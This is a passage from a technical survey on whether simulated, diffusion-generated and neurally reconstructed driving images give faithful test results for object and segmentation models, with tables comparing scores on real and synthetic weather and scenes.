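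Stocco and colleagues instead examined the images just before each failure and took the correct angle from the most similar labelled image in the training data. The offline and closed-loop results now mostly agreed, both in the simulator and on a small radio-controlled car. The offline errors visibly built up in most sequences that led to a failure.

The two findings are compatible. Offline errors can predict a failure if the tester examines the right images. Stocco and colleagues obtained those images by letting the network drive until it failed, so their result does not show that a fixed set of recordings would have exposed the same failures. In 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues still listed disagreement between offline and closed-loop tests as a known problem in testing automated cars.

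The disagreement may differ in size for object detectors. A wrong steering angle moves the car immediately, whereas a missed pedestrian affects it only through the tracker and the planner. These can compensate for a brief miss, so an offline test of a detector may also be too pessimistic, as offline tests of the steering networks almost never were.

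## Tests on generated and reconstructed scenes

Game engines can render almost any scene a tester describes, but their streets look artificial. Diffusion models and neural rendering produce images closer to real recordings. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) note in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* that researchers have studied synthetic images much less for testing models than for training them.

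### Drawing a street from a label map

A label map gives the class of every pixel. If a generator draws a foggy street that follows the map, the map can serve as ground truth for the new image. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, tested this idea with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public model that generates images from text:

1. They added ControlNet, a trainable copy of part of the network that takes a label map as extra input, and left Stable Diffusion itself unchanged.
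2. They trained ControlNet to reproduce Cityscapes training images from their label maps and from automatically written captions.
3. They took label maps from the Cityscapes validation set and added "in fog", "in rain", "in snow", "in night" or "in india" to the captions.
4. Starting from random noise, the model drew each new image in 25 steps.

This training used no images of the new conditions, although Stable Diffusion had probably seen many during its original training.

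Loiseau and colleagues then tested 40 segmentation models, all trained only on Cityscapes, on the generated images and on real ones. The real images came from ACDC and, for India, from the Indian Driving Dataset. The table shows the correlation between the models' mIoU on generated images and on real ones.

| Source of the test images | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
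| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| SDXL, a larger version | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| TSIT, an image-translation network | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | – | – |
| Physical fog model | – | – | – | 0.82 | – |

TSIT needed real images of each condition for training. With 40 models, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval of about 0.73 to 0.92, so most differences in the table could be due to chance. The true uncertainty is larger, because many of the models are variants of the same design.

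The generated images were most useful where conditions differed most from Cityscapes. At night, their correlation with real scores was more than twice that of the ordinary Cityscapes images. In fog, the ordinary images had a correlation of 0.78, slightly higher than that of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 images. The standard fog filter reached only 0.70, so it predicted the models' scores in real fog less well than images with no fog. Physically modelled fog reached 0.82, which is hard to reconcile with the weak correlation between simulated and real fog found elsewhere. The choice of models or the density of the fog may explain the difference.

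A high correlation supports a ranking of models, but the scores may still be wrong. If every model scored 20 points higher on the generated images than on real ones, the correlation would not change. The correlation also varied by class. For cars it was between 0.61 and 0.78 in all five conditions, but it was only 0.07 for sky in rain and −0.16 for bicycles in India.

Loiseau and colleagues also used the generated images to choose the constants for temperature scaling, which corrects a model's confidence by dividing its raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This reduced the calibration error on real images for 72.5% of the models in the India condition and at least 90% in each of the other conditions. They did not test object detectors.

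### Inserting unfamiliar objects

In a second experiment, Loiseau and colleagues added 42 kinds of object that have no class in Cityscapes, such as elephants, sofas and refrigerators. For each image, their program chose a square in the street scene, used Stable Diffusion to draw the object there, and lightly reprocessed the result to hide the seams. A separate model, Grounded Segment Anything, then outlined the object, given its name.

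A segmentation model has to assign an inserted elephant's pixels to one of the classes it was trained on, but it should do so with low confidence. Loiseau and colleagues measured how well each model's confidence separated the inserted objects from the rest of the scene, and compared the results with those on real photographs of unusual objects. They used all 23,040 generated images and a set of 656 that people had selected for realism. The correlations between results on generated images and real photographs were around 0.8 for the selected set and somewhat lower for the full set. As a control, they inserted cars, which were among the training classes, and the models responded to these much as they did to real cars.

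Realism mattered less for training. Models trained to recognise unfamiliar objects did about equally well with either set. Hofmeijer and colleagues likewise report several studies in which making synthetic training images more varied helped more than making them more realistic. A generator that is useful for training may therefore be unsuitable for testing.

### Rebuilding a recorded drive

A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a model that stores the colour and density at each point in space. A program adjusts it until the images it renders match the recorded ones. Gaussian splatting instead represents the scene as a large number of soft, coloured ellipsoids, which a computer can draw much faster. The colour of a pixel is

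C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁),

where the ellipsoids are in order of distance, cᵢ is the colour of ellipsoid i and αᵢ its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest has an opacity of 0.6 and the next 0.5, they contribute 60% and 20% of the colour, and whatever lies behind contributes the remaining 20%. Many programs store moving vehicles separately from the background, so the tester can move a car and its ground-truth box together.

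Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, tested whether three detectors respond to rendered images as they do to real ones. They rebuilt drives from nuScenes with NeuRAD, then the leading NeRF method for driving, and rendered frames they had withheld from the reconstruction. The detectors predict 3D boxes from camera images, and a box counts as a match if its centre is close enough to the object's. To measure agreement, Lindström and colleagues scored the detections on rendered images as if those on real images were the ground truth, then did the reverse and averaged the two scores.

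| Detector | AP, real images | AP, rendered images | Share kept | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 42% | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 52% | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76% | 76.6 |

PETR and BEVFormer were almost equal on real images but 9 points apart on rendered ones, so a tester who relied on the rendered images would wrongly conclude that BEVFormer was much better. The lower scores came mainly from missed objects and false alarms rather than badly placed boxes. NeuRAD treats every road user as a rigid body, which suits cars better than walking pedestrians.

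Lindström and colleagues reduced the gap by training the detectors on real photographs to which a second network had added typical NeRF flaws. FCOS3D's AP on rendered images rose to 24.5 and BEVFormer's to 33.0. PETR's rose to 26.1, but its AP on real images fell from 38.6 to 31.4. This training changes the detector, so the test results apply to the car only if the developer installs the retrained version.

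The experiment covers 111 daytime scenes without heavy rain, because no neural rendering method for driving could handle lens flare and water spray at the time. A reconstruction also keeps the weather of the original drive unless another model changes it.

### Away from the recorded path

In a closed-loop test, the simulated car may change lanes, so its cameras view the scene from positions where no images were recorded. Lindström and colleagues moved the virtual cameras up to 2 metres sideways and tested detectors already trained on NeRF-like images. BEVFormer's AP fell from 32.3 to 26.9, and FCOS3D's from 23.3 to 16.5. Rendering flaws may not be the only cause, since the new position can hide objects or show them from an unfamiliar angle.

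Separating these effects requires real photographs from the new position. *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark* (2024) describes a collection of 90,810 frames that show the same places from other cameras, other vehicles or repeat drives. A tester could run a detector on a rendered view and a real one from the same position, though the traffic may differ between drives.

Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction*, explain why Gaussian splatting deteriorates away from the recorded driving path. A single drive captures each surface from few angles, so misplaced ellipsoids can still produce the correct image from the original camera positions. From a few metres to the side, those ellipsoids appear as floating blobs, and surfaces the camera never captured appear as holes. Che and colleagues use a diffusion model to repair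 the new views, then transfer the repairs to the 3D scene. The diffusion model alone still produced blur or invented content, so they gave it the nearest real photograph and a laser scan of the scene as guidance.

*Instant NuRec* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a network that turns 10 to 20 seconds of multi-camera video into a Gaussian scene in about 1.5 seconds, compared with hours for some earlier methods. On held-out data, its peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel error, was 2 decibels better than the strongest rival's, which corresponds to about 37% less squared error. However, Lindström and colleagues found that detection agreement followed pixel error less closely than it followed LPIPS, which compares images using neural-network features, and FID, which compares the overall statistics of similar features between two sets of images.

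### Driving world models

A driving world model generates video of a drive from inputs such as earlier frames, the car's planned path, a road map and the bounding boxes of other road users. It can produce traffic that nobody recorded. Most of these models output only images, with no 3D scene to keep objects consistent between views.

In *WorldLens*, Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) ran BEVFusion, a detector trained on real data, on videos from six world models. The detection score combines average precision with the accuracy of the matched boxes, and the tracking score also reflects whether objects keep their identity. To measure object realism, they used classifiers trained on real images to score individual vehicles and pedestrians. The last row of the table gives what they call the empirical maximum.

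| World model | Detection | Tracking | Object realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiST-4D | 33.2 | 15.3 | 30.3 |
| DriveDreamer-2 | 30.9 | 13.3 | 27.4 |
| X-Scene | 29.9 | 8.8 | 27.2 |
| DreamForge | 26.7 | 10.3 | 32.0 |
| MagicDrive | 22.4 | 7.9 | 28.5 |
| OpenDWM | 22.0 | 6.9 | 36.3 |
| Empirical maximum | 44.7 | 36.3 | 60.2 |

OpenDWM had the most realistic objects, and human judges rated its videos the most realistic (though only 2.8 out of 10), but the detector scored lowest on them. The two models whose videos led to the highest detection scores also receive real frames as input, which may explain part of their advantage.

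Other comparisons show a smaller gap. The survey *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025) lists an AP of 37.9 on real nuScenes images and up to 35.5 on generated ones. Results were much worse in the closed-loop tests in *WorldLens*, where driving software completed at most 13.5% of its route in a generated world before it crashed, left the road or ran out of time. *WorldLens* gives no figure for the same software with real images, so the software itself may have caused some of these failures.

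### When the labels do not match the image

Generated images do not always match the map that guided them. An object the generator omits counts as a miss even for a perfect detector, an extra one can count as a false alarm, and a misplaced one can count as both.

If a generator omits 8 of the 100 objects in a label map and invents 5 others, a perfect detector will have a measured recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.95. The error is more serious if its size varies with the simulated condition. If the generator omits 2% of the objects in clear weather and 12% in fog, the recall of a detector that finds 90% of the visible objects in both will appear to drop from 88% to 79%.

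Small objects are especially at risk. Stable Diffusion 1.5 works on a compressed image in which each cell covers 8 × 8 pixels. Loiseau and colleagues had halved the resolution of the Cityscapes images, so each cell covered 16 × 16 original pixels, about the size of a distant pedestrian. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), which uses a diffusion model's internal signals to locate the cars it generates, reports similar trouble with vehicles that are smaller than one cell or close together.

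A semantic label map is also too vague for testing an object detector, because it merges touching objects of the same class into one region. The generator may fill the region of two touching cars with one long vehicle or with three. Either result would be correct under mIoU, but the original bounding boxes would be wrong. The tester can avoid this by giving the generator a separate outline for each object.

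Stronger weather can also make the labels less accurate. With SDXL, Loiseau and colleagues had to balance how closely the image followed the label map against how closely it followed the text. They also assumed that every label stays valid after weather is added, even where snow covers the road. Unlike ACDC's annotations, these labels do not mark unclear pixels, so these tests also need a visibility rule.

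### Checking the labels

People can inspect generated images for errors. For *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), the researchers discarded images with invented, merged, deformed or incomplete vehicles. They used a detector to label the remaining vehicles, then checked the labels by eye and corrected mistakes.

Comparing pixels before and after an edit can locate an object when the generator changes only that object. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests whether driving models react to hazards inserted into real photographs. The program draws the ground-truth box around pixels in the object's expected position that changed by more than 40 grey levels, a threshold that excludes the object's faint shadow. The researchers removed 158 of 51,276 samples because the object was not visible. A separate detector found the object in 99.3% of the rest, so unrecognisable objects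 probably don't explain the driving models' failures to react. Some of the models also failed to brake for real stationary vehicles.

A tester can compare the label maps of a reconstructed drive with those of the real recording. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilds recorded drives in CARLA. Its label maps matched the real ones with an IoU of 0.85 for road but only 0.58 for cars, because of position errors and partly hidden vehicles. Bounding boxes from such a reconstruction would be unreliable ground truth for the original photographs.

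Many researchers use another detector to make or check the labels because it is cheap. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) describes training images labelled by the detector OWL-v2 and notes that the quality of such labels often varies. Mixing in real images reduces the harm wrong labels do in training, but in a test every wrong label distorts the score. Changing the labelling detector's confidence threshold doesn't solve the problem. In the aerial study, a low threshold produced more false labels and a high one left more cars unlabelled.

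Using a detector to judge the generated images is also circular. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) used its generator, Dream4Drive, to regenerate the entire nuScenes validation set, then ran a trained detector on the result. It treated a high score as evidence that the images matched their labels, which assumes that the detector is reliable. A robustness test uses the same score to measure the detector's reliability, so it needs separate evidence that the images match their labels.

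Discarding every object the judge fails to find makes the test too easy. Suppose a generator correctly draws 100 pedestrians in fog and the judge finds 70. The detector under test finds 65 of those 70 and 5 of the other 30, so its true recall is 0.70. If the tester keeps only the judge's 70, measured recall rises to 0.93. The two detectors tend to miss the same pedestrians, so the filter removes failures the test is meant to reveal.

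A human check of a random sample, including rejected objects, avoids this. If people examine 300 randomly chosen objects and find no wrong label, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The tester should repeat this check for each condition and generate a clear version of each scene. The difference between the detector's scores on the real photograph and the generated clear image shows how much the generator itself affects the score, before any fog is added.

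### Conditions without real examples

Generators are most attractive for conditions that are hard to photograph, but images of these conditions are also the hardest to check. Loiseau and colleagues generated flooded streets and a burning building, and the stronger segmentation models visibly did better on them. They had no real images for comparison, so the correlations for night and snow support this result only indirectly. A generator trained on few images of floods may make them all look alike, with incorrect reflections of the street in the water, and generating thousands more images would not reveal the mistake.

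## The same models compared in simulation and in reality

The most direct way to check a simulated test is to run the same detector on comparable real images and compare the results. Researchers who do this often conclude that the simulation agrees with reality, but they can mean four different things by "agrees".

### Four kinds of agreement

- Same score: the detector's AP, or another measure, is the same on real and simulated images.
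- Same trend: its score rises and falls by similar amounts as conditions change.
- Same ranking: the detector that does better in simulation also does better in reality.
- Same individual failures: the detector misses the same objects and produces the same false alarms.

An invented example shows how these can come apart. Two detectors, A and B, have the following AP scores on real images and in two simulations:

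| Images | A, clear | A, fog | A, snow | B, clear | B, fog | B, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 60 | 45 | 50 | 50 | 38 | 42 |
| Simulation 1 | 80 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 58 | 62 |
| Simulation 2 | 47 | 45 | 30 | 40 | 39 | 25 |

Every score in Simulation 1 is 20 points higher than in reality, so the simulation ranks the detectors correctly and shows the correct loss in points for each condition. But someone who needs an AP of at least 60 in fog would wrongly approve detector A. Simulation 2 also ranks the detectors correctly and gives A's exact score in fog, but it makes fog seem almost harmless and snow seem the worst condition, when fog is the worst in reality.

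None of these scores shows which objects the detectors missed. Suppose the same 100 pedestrians appear in real images and in simulated copies, and a detector misses 20 in each set. Its recall is 0.80 on both, but if the misses were unrelated, only about four pedestrians would be missed in both sets. Even if the detector found the same pedestrians in both, its AP could differ if the false alarms, confidence scores or fit of the boxes differed.

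Models may rank differently in simulated and real weather even when the simulation looks realistic. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, matches some visual properties of its synthetic rain and snow to real photographs, but cautions that this does not test whether robustness rankings carry over to real weather. It also notes that two corruptions can affect a set of models similarly for different reasons.

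Researchers usually measure agreement on trends or rankings with a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely pairs of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's compares only their order. Both equal 1 for simulation 1 despite its 20-point error. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which concerns robot control, adds a measure that weights each ranking mistake by the difference between the two models' real-world scores, so swapping two nearly equal models counts for little.

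### Real KITTI videos and their clones

*The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (2024), by Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at the Dutch organisation TNO, compared two detectors on five KITTI videos and their rendered clones from *Virtual KITTI 2*. The detectors, YOLOv8l and YOLOv8n, were a large and a small version of the same design, both trained on COCO. The researchers counted a detection of a car, truck or bus as correct at an IoU of only 0.25, because they cared more about finding vehicles than about how well the boxes fit.

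| Scene | YOLOv8n, real | YOLOv8n, clone | YOLOv8l, real | YOLOv8l, clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01, crowded urban area | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 02, urban road and busy junction | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 06, mostly stationary camera at a junction | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 18, forest road | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 20, motorway | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The real and simulated scores agree in scene 02 and differ by 0.12 to 0.15 in scene 01. Both detectors did best in scene 18 and worst in scene 02, on both real and simulated images. The order of the other three scenes changes, with scene 06 fourth in reality and second in the clones. Spearman's correlation between the real and simulated order is 0.7 for each detector, though five scenes are too few for a firm estimate.

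YOLOv8l beat YOLOv8n in every scene, real and simulated. This is weak evidence that the clones rank detectors correctly, because a larger version of the same design would probably win on almost any set of street images.

In scene 02, where the real and simulated scores matched, YOLOv8l found 67% of the labelled vehicles in both versions but produced 1,099 false alarms on the real video and 524 on the clone. A paired test, which compares the real and simulated scores frame by frame, also found a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.014), though it overstates the certainty because it treats consecutive video frames as independent.

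It is unclear how the researchers calculated the scores. They define AP as precision at an IoU of 0.25, averaged over the vehicle classes, which would ignore missed vehicles. Their counts do not fit this definition. For YOLOv8l in scene 01, overall precision was 46% on the real video and 80% on the clone, yet the reported score is higher on the real video. Recall was also higher on the real video, at 88% compared with 68%. The researchers averaged over frames and classes, which could explain part of the mismatch, but the figures look more like ordinary AP, in which low-confidence false alarms barely lower the score.

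### Differences in the labels

The real and simulated versions of scene 01 differ greatly in their ground truth.

| Scene 01, YOLOv8l | Real | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled vehicles | 2,898 | 5,327 |
| Detections | 5,581 | 4,559 |
| False alarms | 3,028 | 913 |
| Misses | 345 | 1,681 |

KITTI's annotators left out many partly hidden cars, while the renderer labelled every vehicle in view. Fokkinga and colleagues removed simulated boxes less than 15 pixels wide or high, but this left in larger vehicles that were mostly hidden. In one frame they inspected, some of the detections counted as false alarms in the real image were correct detections of unlabelled cars. Most of the vehicles counted as misses in the simulated image were ones a person could barely see.

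The labels therefore lower precision on the real video and recall on the clone. If 1,500 of the 3,028 false alarms on the real video were unlabelled vehicles, true precision would be 73% instead of 46%. The 0.12 difference in YOLOv8l's score could come from the graphics, the labels or both, and the published figures are not enough to determine which.

The real and simulated scenes were unusually well matched, but they were not exact copies, even when they had equal numbers of labels. Scene 18 has 1,413 labelled vehicles in each version, but YOLOv8l produced 1,022 false alarms on the real video and 267 on the clone. Many real vehicles were missing from the clone. One real frame shows at least five cars, and its simulated copy shows three. The virtual camera also seemed to point slightly higher than the real one.

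Labels can also differ in how tightly the boxes fit. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) describes detectors for roadside laser scanners trained on digital twins, which are simulated copies of particular real places. The twins had smaller objects and tighter boxes than the real data, and no walking pedestrians. If human annotators draw boxes 10% longer, wider and higher than a twin's, a detector that reproduces the twin's boxes exactly has a three-dimensional IoU of at most 0.75 with theirs. KITTI-C requires 0.7 for cars, so the difference in labels alone would account for most of the permitted error.

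A detector can miss many more objects in real images than in synthetic ones even when its precision changes little. In *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026), a detector for assembly parts had a precision of 99.5% on synthetic images and 97.4% on real ones, but its recall fell from 98.5% to 75.5%. The real images had labels without bounding boxes, so the real test did not check where the detector placed its boxes. The detector was trained only on synthetic images, which favours the synthetic test.

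To separate the effect of labels from that of graphics, testers can have the same people label a sample of real and simulated images by the same visibility rule. They can then score the detector against these labels and compare the new scores with the original ones.

### A rebuilt junction in Eindhoven

Fokkinga and colleagues also rebuilt a Dutch road junction in the game engine Unity, using aerial images and 3D models of the buildings. They reproduced four conditions from real videos, adding street lamps and headlights at night and reflections on the wet road. The program placed vehicles at random along the lanes, so the simulated frames match the real ones in location and conditions but not in traffic.

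| Condition | Real, YOLOv8n | Real, YOLOv8l | Simulated, YOLOv8n | Simulated, YOLOv8l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Daylight and rain | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Night | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Night and rain | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.59 |

Between dry daylight and rain at night, YOLOv8n's score fell by similar amounts in reality (0.14) and in the simulation (0.17), but for different reasons. Darkness alone lowered the score by 0.03 in reality and 0.19 in the simulation. Adding rain at night lowered it by another 0.11 in reality but raised it by 0.02 in the simulation. An engineer who relied on the simulation would work on darkness, although rain caused most of the real loss.

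The interaction between darkness and rain, calculated as for fog at night, is −0.09 in reality and +0.03 in the simulation for YOLOv8n, and −0.15 in reality and +0.04 in the simulation for YOLOv8l. The simulation still ranked the two detectors correctly in all four conditions, but it exaggerated YOLOv8l's lead. On rainy nights, that lead was 0.08 in reality and 0.21 in the simulation.

The real dataset is small, with 60 labelled frames per condition compared with 1,000 simulated ones, and between 201 and 461 vehicles compared with more than 6,000. YOLOv8l missed 22% of real vehicles on the dry night and 35% on the rainy one. If every vehicle were an independent observation, this 13-point difference would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The true margin is wider because all 60 frames come from one video and the same waiting car can appear in several of them. Fokkinga and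 colleagues report p < 0.001 for every difference between real and simulated scores, which is hard to believe for the gap of 0.02 on rainy nights.

The mix of vehicles also affected the scores. The simulation had one truck for every eight cars, a higher proportion of trucks than in the real videos, and the detectors often missed the simulated trucks or labelled them as cars. Counting only cars brought the real and simulated scores closer, although most of the differences remained statistically significant.

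### Correlations across segmentation models

TNO's study tested only two detectors, so it provides little evidence about rankings. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares many more models, but for segmentation. The researchers tested 26 combinations of backbone and design trained on Cityscapes, from the early UNet to the recent InternImage. They used Cityscapes images with the 15 standard filters at severity 3, and ACDC's real images of fog, rain, snow and night. The table shows Pearson's correlation between the models' mIoU scores on the two kinds of image.

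| Filtered images | Real images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 filters | ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

With 26 models, the 95% intervals are about 0.53 to 0.89 for the average, 0.72 to 0.94 for snow and −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. Many of the models are closely related, so the real uncertainty is larger. The weak result for night is unsurprising because the brightness filter makes images lighter.

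Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that filters are a reliable substitute for real bad weather when comparing models, but warn that this does not hold for every condition. The correlation supports only the claim about ranking. As with simulation 1, the scores themselves could still be far too high. The correlation also doesn't show which condition is hardest, because the models could rank in the same order under filtered and real snow but lose twice as many points under the filter.

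A high correlation also doesn't show that a filter resembles the weather it is named after. The frost filter, which lays a picture of frost over the image, predicted scores in real fog better than the fog filter did. This is probably because some models are better than others on almost any difficult image. In Loiseau and colleagues' test, even unaltered Cityscapes images predicted scores in real fog. The fog filter's correlation in that test was 0.70, twice the figure here, so the result depends heavily on which models the researchers include.

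No study has compared detectors in simulated and real conditions on this scale. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tests segmentation models in real weather but tests its 61 detectors only on synthetic corruptions. Michaelis and colleagues' comparison with BDD100K covered only one detector design.

### Detectors in real bad weather

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) provide a real-world reference for simulated tests. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC without further training. They scored the detectors by AP at an IoU of 0.50, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people.

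| Detector | AP, clear | Loss in fog | Loss in rain | Loss in snow | Loss at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Mahin and colleagues count any gain in AP as a loss of zero. For example, Faster R-CNN's AP rose from 0.56 on clear images to 0.60 in fog. Fog is unlikely to have helped it, so the scenes must differ in other ways. The clear images come from BDD100K and the others from ACDC, which was recorded with different cameras on different streets. ACDC also contains clear daytime images of the same places, which would have made a better baseline.

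Rare classes strongly affect these averages. The fog images contain only 23 buses, and most detectors scored higher on them than on buses in clear weather, while AP for people fell by 9% to 13%. The night images contain 22 trucks and 57 buses, and YOLO11m's AP for trucks fell by 91%. Its average AP loss at night drops from 54% to 27% when only cars and people are counted.

The ranking barely changed between clear and bad weather. Only Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8n swapped places, with Faster R-CNN ahead on the average of the four conditions. A simulated test's ranking is therefore informative only if it predicts the bad-weather ranking better than clear images do. DETR's low score on clear images suggests that the shared training settings did not suit it, so its last place is weak evidence about transformer-based detectors in general.

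### Real and simulated fog, snow and glare

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared real and simulated weather in *S2R-Bench*. They recorded about 700 km of driving in and around Beijing in the winter of 2023–24 and used several existing programs to add bad weather to their clear recordings. One of the detectors, SMOKE, predicts three-dimensional boxes from one camera image. The table shows its AP for cars after training on clear recordings.

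| Condition | Real | KITTI-C's program | MultiCorrupt | RoboDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 25.2 | 21.8 | 31.4 | 23.1 |
| Moderate snow | 9.1 | 15.4 | 22.4 | 16.4 |
| Fog | 7.9 | 29.9 | 22.7 | 30.6 |
| Strong light | 22.4 | 15.5 | 16.5 | 31.5 |
| Blur | 15.0 | 23.3 | 29.6 | 28.6 |

Wang and colleagues call a simulation good if its score is within 30% of the real one. All three programs pass in light snow, but none passes in fog, where the simulated scores are about three to four times the real ones. Fog was also the hardest of these conditions in reality but the easiest in KITTI-C's program.

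The researchers matched the type of condition but not the individual scenes, so differences between scenes may also have affected the scores. PointPillars, a detector for laser data, had an AP of 54.1 in real light snow and 58.2 in real moderate snow, but at most 34.4 in every simulated condition. Snow does not help a laser scanner, so the real snowy scenes were probably easier for other reasons. Some of SMOKE's gap in fog could likewise come from differences in traffic or distance.

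Agreement between simulated and real scores also depended on the detector's training. After training on real recordings of bad weather, SMOKE scored 21.5 in real fog and between 18.9 and 20.0 in the three simulations, so the same simulated fog now passed the 30% test. After training on simulated data, SMOKE scored 4.55 both in real strong light and in two of the simulations. This match isn't useful evidence, because the detector hardly worked in either case.

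### Where the comparisons agree and clash

In most comparisons, detectors did poorly at night. It was the worst condition for Mahin and colleagues' detectors, for Faster R-CNN on BDD100K and for the models tested in SHIFT. At the Eindhoven junction, however, darkness alone barely affected the scores on real data. The fixed camera and street lamps there may have made detection at night easier than it is from a moving car.

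The fog results conflict. Fog more than halved Faster R-CNN's AP in the simulated SHIFT dataset but did not reduce it in the real ACDC dataset, which makes simulated fog look too severe. In *S2R-Bench*, simulated fog looks far too mild. Differences in fog density could explain much of this, but neither Mahin and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report visibility in metres, so nobody can match the real fog to a simulated setting.

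Results also differ between real datasets. Faster R-CNN lost 1% of its AP in BDD100K's rain and 19% in ACDC's, although the two studies used different classes and IoU thresholds. Researchers therefore need to measure how much two real datasets differ before attributing a gap to the simulator. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) does this for a traffic cone detector by comparing real images with other real images. *Is Synthetic Dataset Reliable for Benchmarking Generalizable Person Re-Identification?* (2022) applies the same idea to rankings, testing whether those from a synthetic dataset match those from real datasets about as well as the real datasets' rankings match each other.

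### Matching individual failures

None of these studies tested whether a detector misses the same objects in simulation and in reality. Fokkinga and colleagues saw similar mistakes in real and simulated images of the Eindhoven junction, such as labelling vehicles near the top corners as aeroplanes. But their simulated traffic was random, so they could not match individual vehicles between the two. The closest evidence comes from Lindström and colleagues' tests of neural reconstructions, in which agreement between detections on real and rendered frames ranged from 46 to 77 out of 100.

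Checking simulated results against reality requires real scenes with precise records of every object's position, orientation, colour and type. *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (2024) states that no suitable dataset existed at the time. It instead hides parts of cars in real images by controlled amounts and compares the effect on detection with the effect in synthetic scenes. This tests only how detection changes as cars are hidden, not whether results match across whole scenes. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) pairs real driving scenes with copies in a digital twin, but reports that the rendered views still differ noticeably from the real ones.

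With paired scenes, a tester can match each real object to its simulated copy and count the objects the detector misses in both. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 pedestrians in reality and 30 in simulation, and 15 pedestrians are missed in both. The simulation reproduced 75% of the real failures, and half of the simulated failures also occurred in reality. If the misses were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about six. Since moving an image by one pixel can change a detection, the tester should also count how often the detector's results differ between two nearly identical real frames.

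## Measuring whether a simulator is faithful enough

The same simulated images can be faithful for one detector and misleading for another. In *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation*, Elmquist, Serban and Negrut drove a small robot car between red and green cones in a laboratory and recreated the drive in simulation. They ran two versions of the YOLOv5 detector on both sets of images. The version trained on real photographs fitted its boxes almost equally well in both sets, while the version trained on simulated images behaved very differently on each set.

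Fidelity also depends on the purpose of the test. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) gives the example of a generator that draws a pedestrian 200 metres away with the wrong outline, which is harmless when the test is of a slow-moving car. Training and testing are also different purposes, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) separates measures of the gap between simulation and reality from measures of how well a system trained in simulation performs in reality.

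Under most of Cheng and colleagues' definitions of fidelity, a simulated image is faithful if some real image of the same scenario lies within a chosen distance of it. The definitions differ in whether that distance compares pixels, the model's outputs or its internal features. Testers have a limited number of real photographs, so the closest one they have may be further away than the closest possible one. The measured distance therefore tends to overstate the gap, which is a safer error than understating it.

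### Image similarity

The simplest measures compare a simulated image with a matching photograph, pixel by pixel or by features such as edges and contrast. Cheng and colleagues show that even a very close match guarantees the same output only if the model's output is stable under changes of that size. Detectors often lack this stability. For example, moving an image by one pixel can make a detection disappear.

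Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, tested 13 image measures with YOLOv3, an older box detector. They used two image-translation networks, pix2pix and CycleGAN, to make 1,064 Virtual KITTI images look more like their real KITTI counterparts. They saved each network at three stages of training, which gave six sets of translated images. For each image, they calculated how much YOLOv3's error differed from its error on the real photograph.

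Image similarity was a poor guide to the departure. Two standard measures of similarity, peak signal-to-noise ratio and structural similarity, had almost no correlation with the departure on the CycleGAN images (−0.09 to 0.08). On the pix2pix images the correlation was 0.18 to 0.35, so images more similar to the photographs tended to have larger departures.

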